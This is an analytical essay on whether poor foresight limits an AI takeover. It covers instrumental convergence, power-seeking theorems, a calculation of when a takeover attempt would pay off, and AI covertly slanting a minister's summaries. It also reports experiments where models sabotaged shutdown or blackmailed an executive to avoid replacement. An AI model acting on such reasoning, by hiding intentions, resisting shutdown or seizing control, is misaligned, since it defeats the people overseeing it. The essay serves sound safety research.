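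It is uncertain how much a warning helps. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that telling people about a chatbot's persuasive intent reduced its influence by an estimated two points or more on each of the 60 British policy issues studied. But in *Just the Facts* (2026), a similar warning did not detectably weaken an AI's ability to talk people out of conspiracy theories. The best estimate was a reduction of about 1.8 points, but the data were compatible with a reduction of 6, so the two findings may not conflict. Earlier research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues suggests that merely labelling a message as AI-generated does little.

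Opponents can also make corrections. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had AI models argue for conspiracy theories with people unsure about them. Belief in the theories rose, but later corrections reversed the effect. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) explains that persuasion works by giving people reasons, which they can inspect and reject. This is less reassuring when people cannot check the facts, and participants in Hackenburg's experiments were largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

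Covert persuasion can also go unnoticed for a long time. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyses an experiment in which undisclosed AI accounts debated people on a Reddit forum where users try to change one another's views. The experiment had run for months before the researchers themselves told the moderators. The disclosure caused an ethical backlash that made them stop, and Reddit let the moderators publish an archive of the AI's comments.

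An AI with a trusted job would have less need to hide its contacts. If it summarised documents for a minister every morning, nobody would find its messages suspicious, and it could see how the minister reacted to each summary and adjust the next one. Each summary might influence the minister only slightly, but the AI would not have to wait for the right subject to come up or persuade anyone to start a conversation. The minister's staff could use feedback control too, by checking a few randomly chosen summaries against the original documents each week. They might then notice a slant and correct it before it affected an important decision.

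## If the limits bind humans too, does the AI keep its advantage?

Chaos, irreducibility and dispersed knowledge limit every planner, so an AI could see only a little way ahead and still beat its human opponents. The outcome depends on how much better the AI plans than they do. In 2022 the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argued in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that this advantage would be small in long-term planning.

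### Barak and Edelman's argument

Barak and Edelman expect AI to surpass humans in many fields, including software engineering, hacking and parts of science. They call most of this work short-term, because people can judge the result as soon as it is finished. Engineers can test a bridge's design, for example, before anyone builds it. Choosing a company's strategy for the next decade is a long-term task, because nobody can judge it with confidence until the company has carried it out.

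Their central claim is that superior intelligence brings smaller and smaller returns as the planning horizon grows. Forecasting further ahead takes more skill and data up to the prediction horizon, beyond which a simple rule of thumb does just as well. They think companies and countries have such a horizon because so many people interact in them over such long periods.

They also think that most accounts of takeover overlook the fact that humans would use AI too. A hostile AI with long-term goals would have to defeat humans aided by AI systems with only short-term goals. It could do this only if those systems were much less useful than AIs with long-term goals in several important fields. Otherwise people could use them to defend themselves, for instance by writing provably secure software.

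Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms, one led by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. In the first, an AI adviser might recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and the human could check whether market share rose. The AI chief executive of the second might instead follow a plan like a queen sacrifice in chess, which makes sense only because of a huge tree of possible moves and countermoves. The firm's board would have to trust it blindly for years. Barak and Edelman doubt that such plans work outside games, because unpredictable events soon make most of the tree irrelevant.

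They also expected long-term planning to be hard to teach by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns from rewards. If each action has a 1 per cent chance of leading to a dead end, 37 per cent of attempts get through 100 actions, but only about one in 23,000 gets through 1,000. The system then has almost no successes to learn from. This part of the argument is dated, since AI systems now run a shop and a café for months at a time. Both businesses have lost money, which weakly supports the view that AI makes a better engineer than chief executive.

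The argument also assumes that a human in charge improves on what the AI would do alone. In the chess tournaments of the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a human and a program consistently beat programs playing alone. Barak and Edelman acknowledge that no major tournament of this kind seems to have been held since AlphaZero greatly raised the standard of computer play, presumably because a human would no longer help. If humans stopped helping in strategy too, people could stay competitive only by letting their own AI make the decisions.

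### What Swedish test scores show about leaders

Barak and Edelman cite Swedish data as evidence that leaders need less intelligence than other professionals. Nearly all young men in Sweden used to take the army's enlistment tests, and *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) compared the results of men born between 1951 and 1980 with their later occupations. The men took the cognitive test at 18 or 19 and received a score from 1 to 9, where 5 meant the middle fifth of the population and 9 meant the top 4 per cent.

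| Occupation | Average cognitive score | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 675 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 1,046 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 1,926 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 568 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 530 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 640 |

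Heads of large companies earned three times as much as doctors but had lower scores. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent. The scores rule that out, because a group from the top 0.1 per cent would average 9.

But the scores show who gets these jobs, not how much intelligence helps someone do them. AI Impacts points out that a trade-off between intelligence and another useful quality, such as charisma, would explain the same figures. The Swedish army also gave men a leadership score after an interview with a psychologist, and Dal Bó and colleagues found that academic economists and political scientists had some of the lowest leadership scores. A company choosing among people may have to accept a lower intelligence test score to get a better leader, but an AI's developers might not face that trade-off.

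The table also contains some evidence against the claim. The average score rises with company size, and members of parliament score higher than mayors. If intelligence mattered less for bigger and more distant decisions, one might expect the opposite, although large companies may have more applicants to choose from.

Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, in *Are CEOs born leaders?*, studied 26,000 chief executives in similar Swedish data. The typical head of a large company was in the top 17 per cent for cognitive ability, and in the top 5 per cent for a combination of cognitive ability, personality and height. Pay rose almost in a straight line with each trait, so there was no sign of a level beyond which more intelligence stopped helping. However, the traits explained only about a tenth of the extra pay that heads of large companies receive. Managers who had a better combination of traits but never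 ran a large company outnumbered the heads of large companies by more than a hundred to one. Knüpfer told Science Norway that the executives do not belong to any "cognitive elite".

Even the division of jobs by planning horizon is doubtful. A reader of Barak and Edelman's essay objected that scientists often follow plans for decades, while many politicians think mainly about the next election. The reader cited the mathematician Richard Hamilton, who outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture long before Grigori Perelman completed the proof.

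Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher who debated the essay with Barak online, thought it defied common sense to deny that some people have a gift for business or war. Barak replied that talent has to fit the situation. Steve Jobs, for instance, succeeded at Apple but failed at his other computer company, NeXT. Kosoy answered that a brilliant mathematician can also solve one problem and fail at another, and that this doesn't show mathematical talent is unimportant.

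None of these data cover minds beyond the human range. Barak did not expect a large change at some much higher level of intelligence, though he conceded that he could not rule one out. He argued that once simple computers pass a certain threshold, they can carry out any calculation, and their total resources then matter more than the complexity of each part. He and Edelman think humanity passed a similar threshold with language. Newton achieved more than Archimedes because he could build on more earlier work, not because he was cleverer. But this history compares people of similar intelligence who had different tools, so it cannot show what greater intelligence would have added. As Kosoy pointed out, two computers that can both carry out any calculation may differ enormously in speed.

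### A smaller gap is still a gap

Writing for AI Impacts, Heninger accepts that intelligence brings smaller returns in chaotic systems but disagrees about why. Good rules of thumb for an unpredictable system are hard to find, so doing as well as possible may still take just as much skill. But each further increase in intelligence helps less, because even the best forecast is poor.

Suppose a human's forecasts lose 10 per cent of their remaining value for every month they look ahead, while an AI's lose 5 per cent. One month ahead, the human's forecast keeps 90 per cent of its value and the AI's keeps 95. Ten months ahead, the figures are 35 and 60 per cent, and five years ahead they are 0.2 and 4.6. The AI's lead grows from 5 points to 25 and then shrinks to about 4. Such an AI would gain a great deal from a ten-month plan but little from a five-year forecast. Nobody has measured these rates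 for politics or war. By late 2026, the best AI forecasters had only matched professional human forecasters on short-term questions.

Some defenders of takeover scenarios reply that the argument from chaos would also rule out human planning, yet humans have built cities and wiped out smallpox. To save the argument, critics of these scenarios would have to show that humans have already found nearly all the useful regularities in the world, while still allowing for the progress everyone expects humans to make.

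This reply refutes the claim that chaos makes ambitious plans impossible. It is less effective against Barak and Edelman, who accept that an AI could make and carry out long-term plans and deny only that it would be much better at this than humans using AI. Even if humans have far more to discover, they might still keep up if their own AI systems discovered it too.

### Growth, noise and long plans

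Kosoy also thought the essay misapplied chaos theory. In many chaotic systems that stay within bounds, the probabilities of different states settle into a fixed pattern, and information about the starting state eventually becomes useless. But wealth and technology have kept growing and are still far from any physical limit, so what a planner builds today can make a lasting difference.

Barak replied that the future has a predictable part, which a simple rule captures about as well as anything can, and a chaotic part, which in the long run is just noise. He added that complicated rules are generally more sensitive to noise.

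Suppose 101 people vote yes or no at random, and a clerk has a 1 per cent chance of miscopying each vote. The errors change which side has the majority only about 5 per cent of the time. But more than 40 per cent of the time they change whether the number of yes votes is odd or even, because a single error is enough to do that. A forecaster with slightly wrong data should therefore prefer rules like majority, whose results small errors rarely change. The best rule need not be simple, though. The neural networks that forecast the weather are very complicated, and they beat simple averages up to about ten days ahead.

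Kosoy was not convinced by Barak's general claim and pointed out that some processes are much slower than others. A planner can start with the slow ones and work backwards to what it should do now. A government that wants more electricity in ten years, for example, can start building power stations today without knowing who will win the next election.

Barak's answer works better for forecasting than for planning. Anyone can extend a growth trend, but a planner wants to grow faster than its rivals. If two companies start at the same size and one grows by 7 per cent a year while the other grows by 5, the faster one is 76 per cent larger after thirty years. To achieve this, it needs slightly better decisions each year, not a thirty-year forecast. But its rival could use AI advisers to improve its decisions too, so the AI's advantage again depends on what AI its opponents have.

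### Skill without a master plan

Kaj Sotala reviewed research on human expertise in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* and agreed that no AI could make a plan that allowed for every possibility. He argued that it would not need one, because experts mostly succeed by recognising a situation and adapting to it. For example, a firefighter rescuing someone might imagine attaching a harness in several places and reject any that would injure the person.

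People can keep only a few things in mind when they mentally simulate events. The psychologist Gary Klein found that these simulations usually involve about three causes and six steps. One professor used just inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange to predict fairly accurately how Poland's economy would respond to the end of socialism. Unemployment rose more slowly than he expected because the government closed fewer unproductive factories than it had promised. Sotala thinks an AI could consider far more causes at once and correct its model after each such mistake.

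The same research confirms that feedback matters. Intelligence analysts, who often never learn whether they were right, make much less reliable judgments than weather forecasters and chess players, and an AI planning a takeover would be in a position similar to the analysts'. Benthall argues that prediction depends on the quality of the data, which an AI cannot improve just by rewriting its own software (*Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017)). Sotala replies that an AI could test its predictions of people against the huge amount of recorded conversation online. That would help it predict ordinary behaviour but, as the Lucas critique implies, would help much less with people who were resisting a takeover.

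Sotala also presents evidence that higher intelligence continues to help at the top of the human range. In a long-running American study of talented young people, 3.8 per cent of those in the lowest quarter of the top 1 per cent later earned patents. The figure was 7.5 per cent for the highest quarter and 19 per cent for the top one in 10,000. But invention is mostly short-term work in Barak and Edelman's sense, so these figures are compatible with their argument.

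### What more intelligence can buy

Amodei suggests asking about the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much a little more intelligence helps when everything else stays the same. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from extra pilots, and he thinks a very intelligent AI would often be limited in the same way by something other than intelligence. He lists five possible limits: the speed of the outside world, missing data, unpredictability, constraints from people and society, and the laws of physics. Particle physicists, for instance, have plenty of clever theories but too little data to choose between them.

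Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 60 days of thinking and 40 of waiting for experiments. Thinking ten times faster cuts the total to 46 days, and thinking a hundred times faster cuts it only to about 41. But an AI that thought a hundred times faster and also found a way to halve the waiting would finish in about 21 days. Amodei expects intelligence to get around many limits like this over time, for example by inventing cell experiments to replace slow animal experiments.

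One of his limits would bind a hostile AI less than its opponents. Laws and concern for others slow down people and well-behaved AI systems, but a hostile AI would respect them only when ignoring them might expose it. This could give it an advantage even over an equally intelligent opponent.

### When a small edge is enough

The form of a contest can matter as much as the planners' skill. Suppose an AI has a 55 per cent chance of winning each of a series of independent contests against humans.

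| What the AI has to do | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Win one contest | 55 per cent |
| Win more than half of 100 contests | 82 per cent |
| Win more than half of 1,000 contests | 99.9 per cent |
| Win ten contests in a row | 0.3 per cent |

A modest edge is almost decisive over a series of contests if the AI can lose many of them and keep going, as a trader or an advertiser can. It helps little in a single irreversible gamble, such as an open attack, and even less in a secret plan that fails if any one step goes wrong. Speed helps in the first case because a faster planner can fit in more contests, and Amodei imagines AI working 10 to 100 times as fast as a human. Defenders who require a person to approve every decision would give up much of that speed.

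The contests also have to be independent. If the AI misunderstands its opponents, it may make the same mistake in all 100, and its chance of success then stays close to 55 per cent. The same is true if it sends out 100 copies of itself that share a weakness.

Starting resources matter as well. Suppose the AI begins with 5 units of resources against its opponents' 95, and the loser of each contest gives the winner one unit. With even odds, the AI would have a 5 per cent chance of eventually taking everything. A 55 per cent chance of winning each contest would raise that to 63 per cent. If it had to stake everything each time, however, it would have only a 9 per cent chance of winning the four contests in a row needed to reach 80 units. An AI that starts small therefore does best with many small bets. Lee's objection that an AI would begin with few resources is strongest if the AI has to win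 quickly.

This model favors the AI because it assumes that opponents keep playing one unit at a time while they lose. Real governments could notice the pattern and unite, or shut down the AI's computers.

### What poker shows, and where it misleads

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, cited by Sotala, describe poker and warfare as uncertain activities in which good decisions still reliably improve the chance of success.

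In January 2017 Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, played 120,000 hands of two-player poker against four leading professionals. Each player started every hand with $20,000 in chips, and Libratus won about $1.8 million in total, or roughly $15 a hand. If the result of a typical hand varied by about $1,500, a player with that edge would be ahead only 54 per cent of the time after 100 hands, but 84 per cent after 10,000 and 98 per cent after 40,000.

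Libratus could not see its opponents' cards and did not depend on predicting their habits. It calculated a strategy that was very hard to exploit, randomising many of its choices, and profited when the professionals made mistakes. In the early 1990s IBM's backgammon program, TD-Gammon, came close to the best human players while looking only two or three moves ahead. The dice made longer calculations nearly useless, but the program had learned from playing itself which positions were likely to win. Both programs had a large advantage over most humans without seeing far ahead.

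But these games gave the programs unusually favourable conditions. The rules were fixed and known, so the programs could practise on a vast number of simulated games, whereas nobody can repeat a coup for practice. Libratus started every hand with $20,000 in chips, so bad luck could not knock it out. Its opponents could not join forces against it in a hand, leave the table with the money or ask an equally good program for advice, all of which people would try against a hostile AI.

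### Would the defenders' AI be good enough, and loyal?

An attacker could lose most of its advantage if defenders had equally capable AI systems. Barak expects hacking to remain a contest in which both sides use AI to search for flaws and neither gains a lasting lead. Kosoy doubts that people could always tell short-term systems exactly what to protect. For example, a proof that a program is secure assumes that the computer running it works as designed, so an attacker might look for a fault in the hardware. Outside software, a perfect defence is even harder to specify.

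The attacker can also choose where to compete. One commenter argued that a superintelligence with no advantage in long-term planning would use short, simple plans relying on its superior engineering or hacking. This is a serious problem for Barak and Edelman, because an AI can pursue a long-term goal through short-term tasks at which they expect AI to excel. Their argument then depends entirely on humans having AI that is just as good at those tasks.

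Another commenter suggested that if AIs with long-term goals were even slightly more useful than short-term systems, nearly every company might adopt them to keep up with competitors. A small advantage in planning could then put such systems in charge of many important decisions without any conflict.

Researchers disagree about whether short-term training reliably produces short-term goals. Barak and Edelman argue that a long-term goal will consistently emerge only if it helps with the task the system is trained on. Their example is GPT-3, an early language model that learned to predict the next word of human writing. GPT-3 could have made its own text very easy to predict by repeating "blah" forever, but it did not, because its training rewarded each prediction separately.

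Kosoy answered that evolution selected humans for reproduction but produced people who want many other things. Another critic described how an AI with a hidden long-term goal might behave well during training so that its developers would not change the goal. The critic saw about a 25 per cent chance that this would become a serious problem that simple fixes would not solve. One of the essay's authors replied that such deception would refute their argument only if it happened almost every time.

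That reply is too optimistic if defenders cannot tell which systems are deceiving them. Suppose each AI model has a 10 per cent chance of being disloyal. If defenders use ten models with independent loyalties, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one is disloyal, but they can use the others to check it. If they use ten copies of one model, there is a 90 per cent chance that all are loyal, but a 10 per cent chance that all are disloyal, with no loyal copy to check the others.

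## Does unpredictability give an AI reason to seek power?

An AI that cannot foresee the future can still prepare for several possible futures. Money, computing power and allies are useful in most of them, so poor foresight might make an AI more inclined to gather these resources and eventually to take control. But poor foresight also makes it harder to be confident that a takeover would work. Economists have studied a similar tension in irreversible decisions.

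### What it is worth to keep a choice open

Option value is the worth of keeping choices open until more is known. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) applied the idea to decisions about developing natural land.

Suppose a government can clear a forest for farmland worth 130. The forest is worth 200 if it contains valuable plants and 20 if it does not, and the two are equally likely, so keeping it forever is worth 110 on average. If the government must decide now, it should clear the forest. But suppose a survey would show within a year whether the plants are there, and waiting would reduce the farmland's value to 120. The government could then keep the forest if it proved valuable and clear it otherwise, which is worth 160 on average (half of 200 plus half of 120). The chance to decide later is therefore worth 30 more than clearing the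 forest now.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, shows that this value depends on the decision being irreversible and on learning something by waiting, not on a dislike of risk. If the survey revealed nothing, waiting would only cost the government 10. Likewise, an AI gains nothing by keeping its options open if it will know no more when it has to choose. Waiting usually helps more when the uncertainty comes from chaos, because people who cannot predict next month's weather will still see it when it arrives.

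Option value can also be small. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value mattered considerably less than ordinary questions, such as how to value the forests' benefits to other countries.

People may also be unsure what they will want. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who choose a menu now and pick one item from it later. Someone booking a restaurant for next week may prefer one that serves both fish and steak to one that serves only one of them, despite planning to eat just one dish. Kreps worked out when uncertainty about future tastes can explain such preferences. An AI that did not know what its users would ask for next month would have a similar reason to value general-purpose resources.

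### A fixed plan or a flexible resource

Suppose an AI can either commit to a plan that yields 10 if it guesses the future correctly and 0 if it does not, or acquire a resource that yields 8 either way. If the guess has probability p of being right, the plan is worth 10p on average, so the resource is better whenever p is below 80 per cent. At 95 per cent, the plan is worth 9.5 and the AI should follow it. At 50 per cent, the plan is worth 5, so the AI should be willing to give up as much as 3 to have the resource instead.

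As foresight gets worse, money, computing power and allies become more valuable compared with any detailed plan. Survival does too, because an AI that is switched off cannot respond to anything.

Poor foresight gives an AI good reason to hold reserves but much less reason to seize control of everything. The example leaves out what the AI might lose in getting the resource. If the AI had to win a fight that lowered its payoff by 4, the resource would be worth only 4, and the plan would be better whenever the guess had more than a 40 per cent chance of being right. An AI can also stay flexible without taking anything from anyone. A company worried about next year usually keeps some cash or arranges a loan, and an AI could similarly rent extra computers when it needed them.

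### The same means for many goals

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that AIs with very different goals would all try to survive, acquire resources, improve themselves and keep their goals unchanged. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later called this instrumental convergence. He argued that some means help with so many final goals, in so many situations, that a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. For example, an AI whose only goal was to calculate digits of pi could calculate more of them with more computers. People might switch it off, and their bodies contain matter it could use to build those computers.

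This argument would apply even to an AI with perfect foresight, which could still use more computers, but poor foresight strengthens it.

### What Turner and colleagues proved

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave part of this argument a mathematical form. They describe the world as a finite set of states, with actions that lead from one state to another, and they describe a goal as a reward for being in each state. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible. Here is a simplified version of their example:

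```
start ---> shut down  (stays off forever)
start ---> room ---> desk    (can stay there)
           room ---> window  (can stay there)
```

An AI that cares only about its long-run average reward will go to the place with the highest reward and stay there. If the rewards are 3 for shutdown, 2 for the desk and 1 for the window, it will shut itself down. But there are six ways to assign these rewards to the three places, and in four of them the desk or the window is best. If the room had 99 places instead of two, shutdown would be best in only 1 per cent of the assignments.

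Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose one choice leads to a set of possible futures that contains a copy of everything the other choice offers. Under certain conditions, for any initial set of rewards, at least as many ways of reassigning those rewards among outcomes favour the choice with more options as favour the other. In Pac-Man, for instance, being caught by a ghost ends the game, while staying alive leaves thousands of outcomes possible. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, although few resemble the game's real scoring.

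They define the power of a state as the reward an optimal agent could get from there, averaged over many possible goals. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1 and the agent is very patient, shutdown has a power of 1/2 and the room with two places has a power of 2/3. With n places, the power is n/(n + 1), so nine places give 0.9 and 99 give 0.99. Extra options soon add very little in this case, but they would keep adding value for longer if a few outcomes were far better than the rest.

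The theorems assume an AI that acts optimally in a finite world whose rules it knows and whose state it can observe. They also count every reassignment of rewards equally, whereas developers try to choose good rewards. Turner and colleagues say that their results do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power, and they only conjecture that it would gather resources at others' expense. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extended the results from optimal policies to many other ways of making decisions.

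These theorems are about an outside observer's uncertainty, whereas in the forest example the government itself did not know what the forest contained. In the room example, the AI knows exactly what it wants and how to get it. If it wants to be at the desk, it gains nothing from being able to reach the window too. So the theorems do not show that poor foresight makes an AI seek more power.

An appendix to the same paper suggests how it could do the opposite. Someone buying a lottery ticket could in principle choose the winning one, but we wouldn't call this the power to win the lottery. Similarly, an AI can't use an option it hasn't learned how to reach, so it may do better with a few options it understands than with many it doesn't.

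### How strong is the tendency?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligence with randomly chosen desires and asks what it would probably do. In a single choice between two actions, it is equally likely to prefer either. When there are more than two, it is slightly biased towards actions that leave less to chance. An action with only one possible result might lead to exactly what the AI wants most, while an action that could end in many different ways is usually middling by the AI's standards.

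Suppose an AI must choose between three actions, two with a known result and one that could end in four equally likely ways. If the strength of its desire for each outcome is drawn at random from a bell curve, it will choose the uncertain action about 28 per cent of the time and each of the others about 36 per cent. Unpredictability therefore gives people a little protection here, because, as Gallow points out, a plan to exterminate humanity might depend sensitively on how people responded and so leave more to chance than the alternatives.

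Gallow also finds a bias towards choices that allow more choices later. Suppose an AI were offered 26 prizes, one a day, and could take only one. It would nearly always turn down the first, which would be its favourite only one time in 26. This differs from a bias towards survival. If the AI could either accept a safe offer that ended the game or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it lived, the bias would favour Russian roulette.

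The AI's third bias is towards keeping its present desires. In one simple case, it would keep them about two times in three. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the general principle, arguing that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

None of these biases by itself makes a takeover attempt likely. Gallow compares them to people's preference for round numbers. Someone asked to pick a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither. A defender of Bostrom could reply that Gallow's one-off choices leave out the main reason for getting resources, which is to do better in later choices. The sequence of prizes partly includes this benefit, but how closely it resembles a takeover depends on details the mathematics does not provide. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*,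 also finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for many goals, but thinks the idea may not help much with prediction.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that even if power is useful to an AI, the AI may not do whatever it takes to get it. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank, even if certain to get away with it, because other things matter too. Anyone who argues that an AI would take over therefore has to show that it would want power so much that it would permanently disempower humanity to get it.

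Thorstad also argues that Turner's method of counting states undermines its own conclusion. The argument replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a huge network of harmless states, such as ones spent counting sheep, which the AI can never leave. Dreamland can have more states than the rest of the AI's world, so by Turner's reasoning most goals would favour going there. If that is right, engineers have an easy way to make AI safe. If it is wrong because a sensible AI would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, then the number of states is also weak evidence of whether an AI would accept shutdown.

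The theorems also don't show which goals training will produce, which is a strong objection to treating them as forecasts. Someone who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her was not equally likely to end up with the opposite preference.

Thorstad's reasons for optimism about language models are weaker. One is that GPT-4o, when asked, refused to give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. A refusal in conversation is poor evidence of what a model would do during a long task with real power. Developers train AI systems to complete such tasks, and training could reward an AI for gaining resources or avoiding interruptions if doing so helps. The AI could then learn to seek power even if most possible goals don't favour it.

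### When uncertainty is a reason to wait

An open takeover attempt resembles clearing a forest, because the AI could not undo it and might learn more about its chances by waiting. People could make those chances harder to judge by creating false opportunities to seize control. If one apparent opportunity in five were real, and the AI could not tell which, a plan that worked 90 per cent of the time on real opportunities would succeed only 18 per cent of the time overall.

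But an AI that waits may still be seeking power. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes an AI that discovers it could tamper with its own reward and receive the maximum forever. People would shut it down if they noticed, so it would have to hide its intentions until it had a workable takeover plan. Meanwhile, it could gradually gain allies and resources, as Cortés did.

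Waiting can also have irreversible effects. The OECD chapter gives the example of climate policy, where delay avoids unrecoverable spending but allows irreversible warming. If an AI waited, its developers might replace it or a rival AI might overtake it.

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) examines how such a decision depends on the AI's patience, the risk of shutdown and the cost of conflict. A simpler calculation shows how much the first two matter. Suppose an AI gets one unit of what it wants in every year that it keeps running, and values each year at a fraction γ of the year before. People shut it down with probability s each year. If it attempts a takeover, success makes it permanently safe but brings no other benefit, and failure means immediate shutdown. The attempt is then worthwhile if its chance of success is greater than

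(1 − γ) / (1 − γ(1 − s))

| Value placed on next year (γ) | Yearly chance of shutdown (s) | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1 per cent | 50 per cent |
| 0.99 | 10 per cent | 9 per cent |
| 0.5 | 1 per cent | 99 per cent |
| 0.5 | 10 per cent | 91 per cent |

An AI that expects its developers to replace it soon may therefore gamble even if it will probably lose, provided it cares about the distant future. If success also gave it ten times as much each year, the chances of success it needs would fall to a tenth of those in the table. *Formal Analysis* adds that people who expected an AI to turn against them would try to shut it down first. This could stop a dangerous AI in time, but an AI that expected it would have more reason to act early.

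### Paying an AI to cooperate

An AI's attitude to risk could matter more than its foresight. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* proposes training AI systems to value each additional unit of resources less than the last. Such an AI would choose $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing, although the gamble is worth $50 on average. It might therefore accept a modest payment for cooperating rather than make a risky attempt to take everything.

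Suppose $1 billion would give an AI half as much satisfaction as controlling all the world's resources, $9 billion would give it 90 per cent as much, and $999 billion would give it 99.9 per cent. If failure left it with nothing, any payment above $1 billion would be better than a takeover attempt with a 50 per cent chance of success. The payment would have to exceed $9 billion if the chance were 90 per cent, and $999 billion if it were 99.9 per cent. Forethought accepts that payment would not work on an AI almost certain to win, and recommends it for earlier and weaker systems.

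One reader objected that cautious AIs would no longer make the failed attempts that could warn people of danger. The reply was that an AI that revealed its bad intentions in return for payment would also warn people, and would do much less harm.

The AI would have to trust people to pay, which is difficult if it expects them to shut it down. It would also have to stay cautious when the stakes were enormous, even though developers can afford to train it only on small gambles. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* tests whether caution carries over in this way, using a small model, Qwen3-8B. Even a cautious AI could be dangerous if it already had a lot to lose and thought that leaving unpredictable humans in charge was riskier than seizing power.

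### What AI systems have done in tests

Some AI models have resisted shutdown or replacement in experiments. In 2025 Palisade Research gave models a series of maths problems and warned that they would be shut down before finishing. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown program in 7 of 100 runs, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. Two Google DeepMind researchers then found that the resistance disappeared when the instructions made clear that allowing shutdown mattered more than finishing the problems. The model may therefore have been trying to complete its task. Omohundro's argument predicts that kind of self-preservation, but here a clearer instruction was enough to stop it.

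Anthropic tested 16 leading models the same year by giving them control of a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail the executive in 96 per cent of runs. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model few other ways to avoid replacement, and knew of no such case in real use. In a related experiment, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55 per cent of the runs where it concluded the situation was real, but in only about 7 per cent of those where it concluded it was being tested.

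Developers have released much more capable models since then, so these rates are weak evidence about current systems. They are still evidence that a trained model can act to avoid shutdown or replacement, which the theorems alone could not establish. But neither experiment varied how well the model could predict the future. Researchers could test whether poor foresight makes an AI seek more power by giving it the same task in a more and a less predictable setting and comparing how many resources it tries to acquire.
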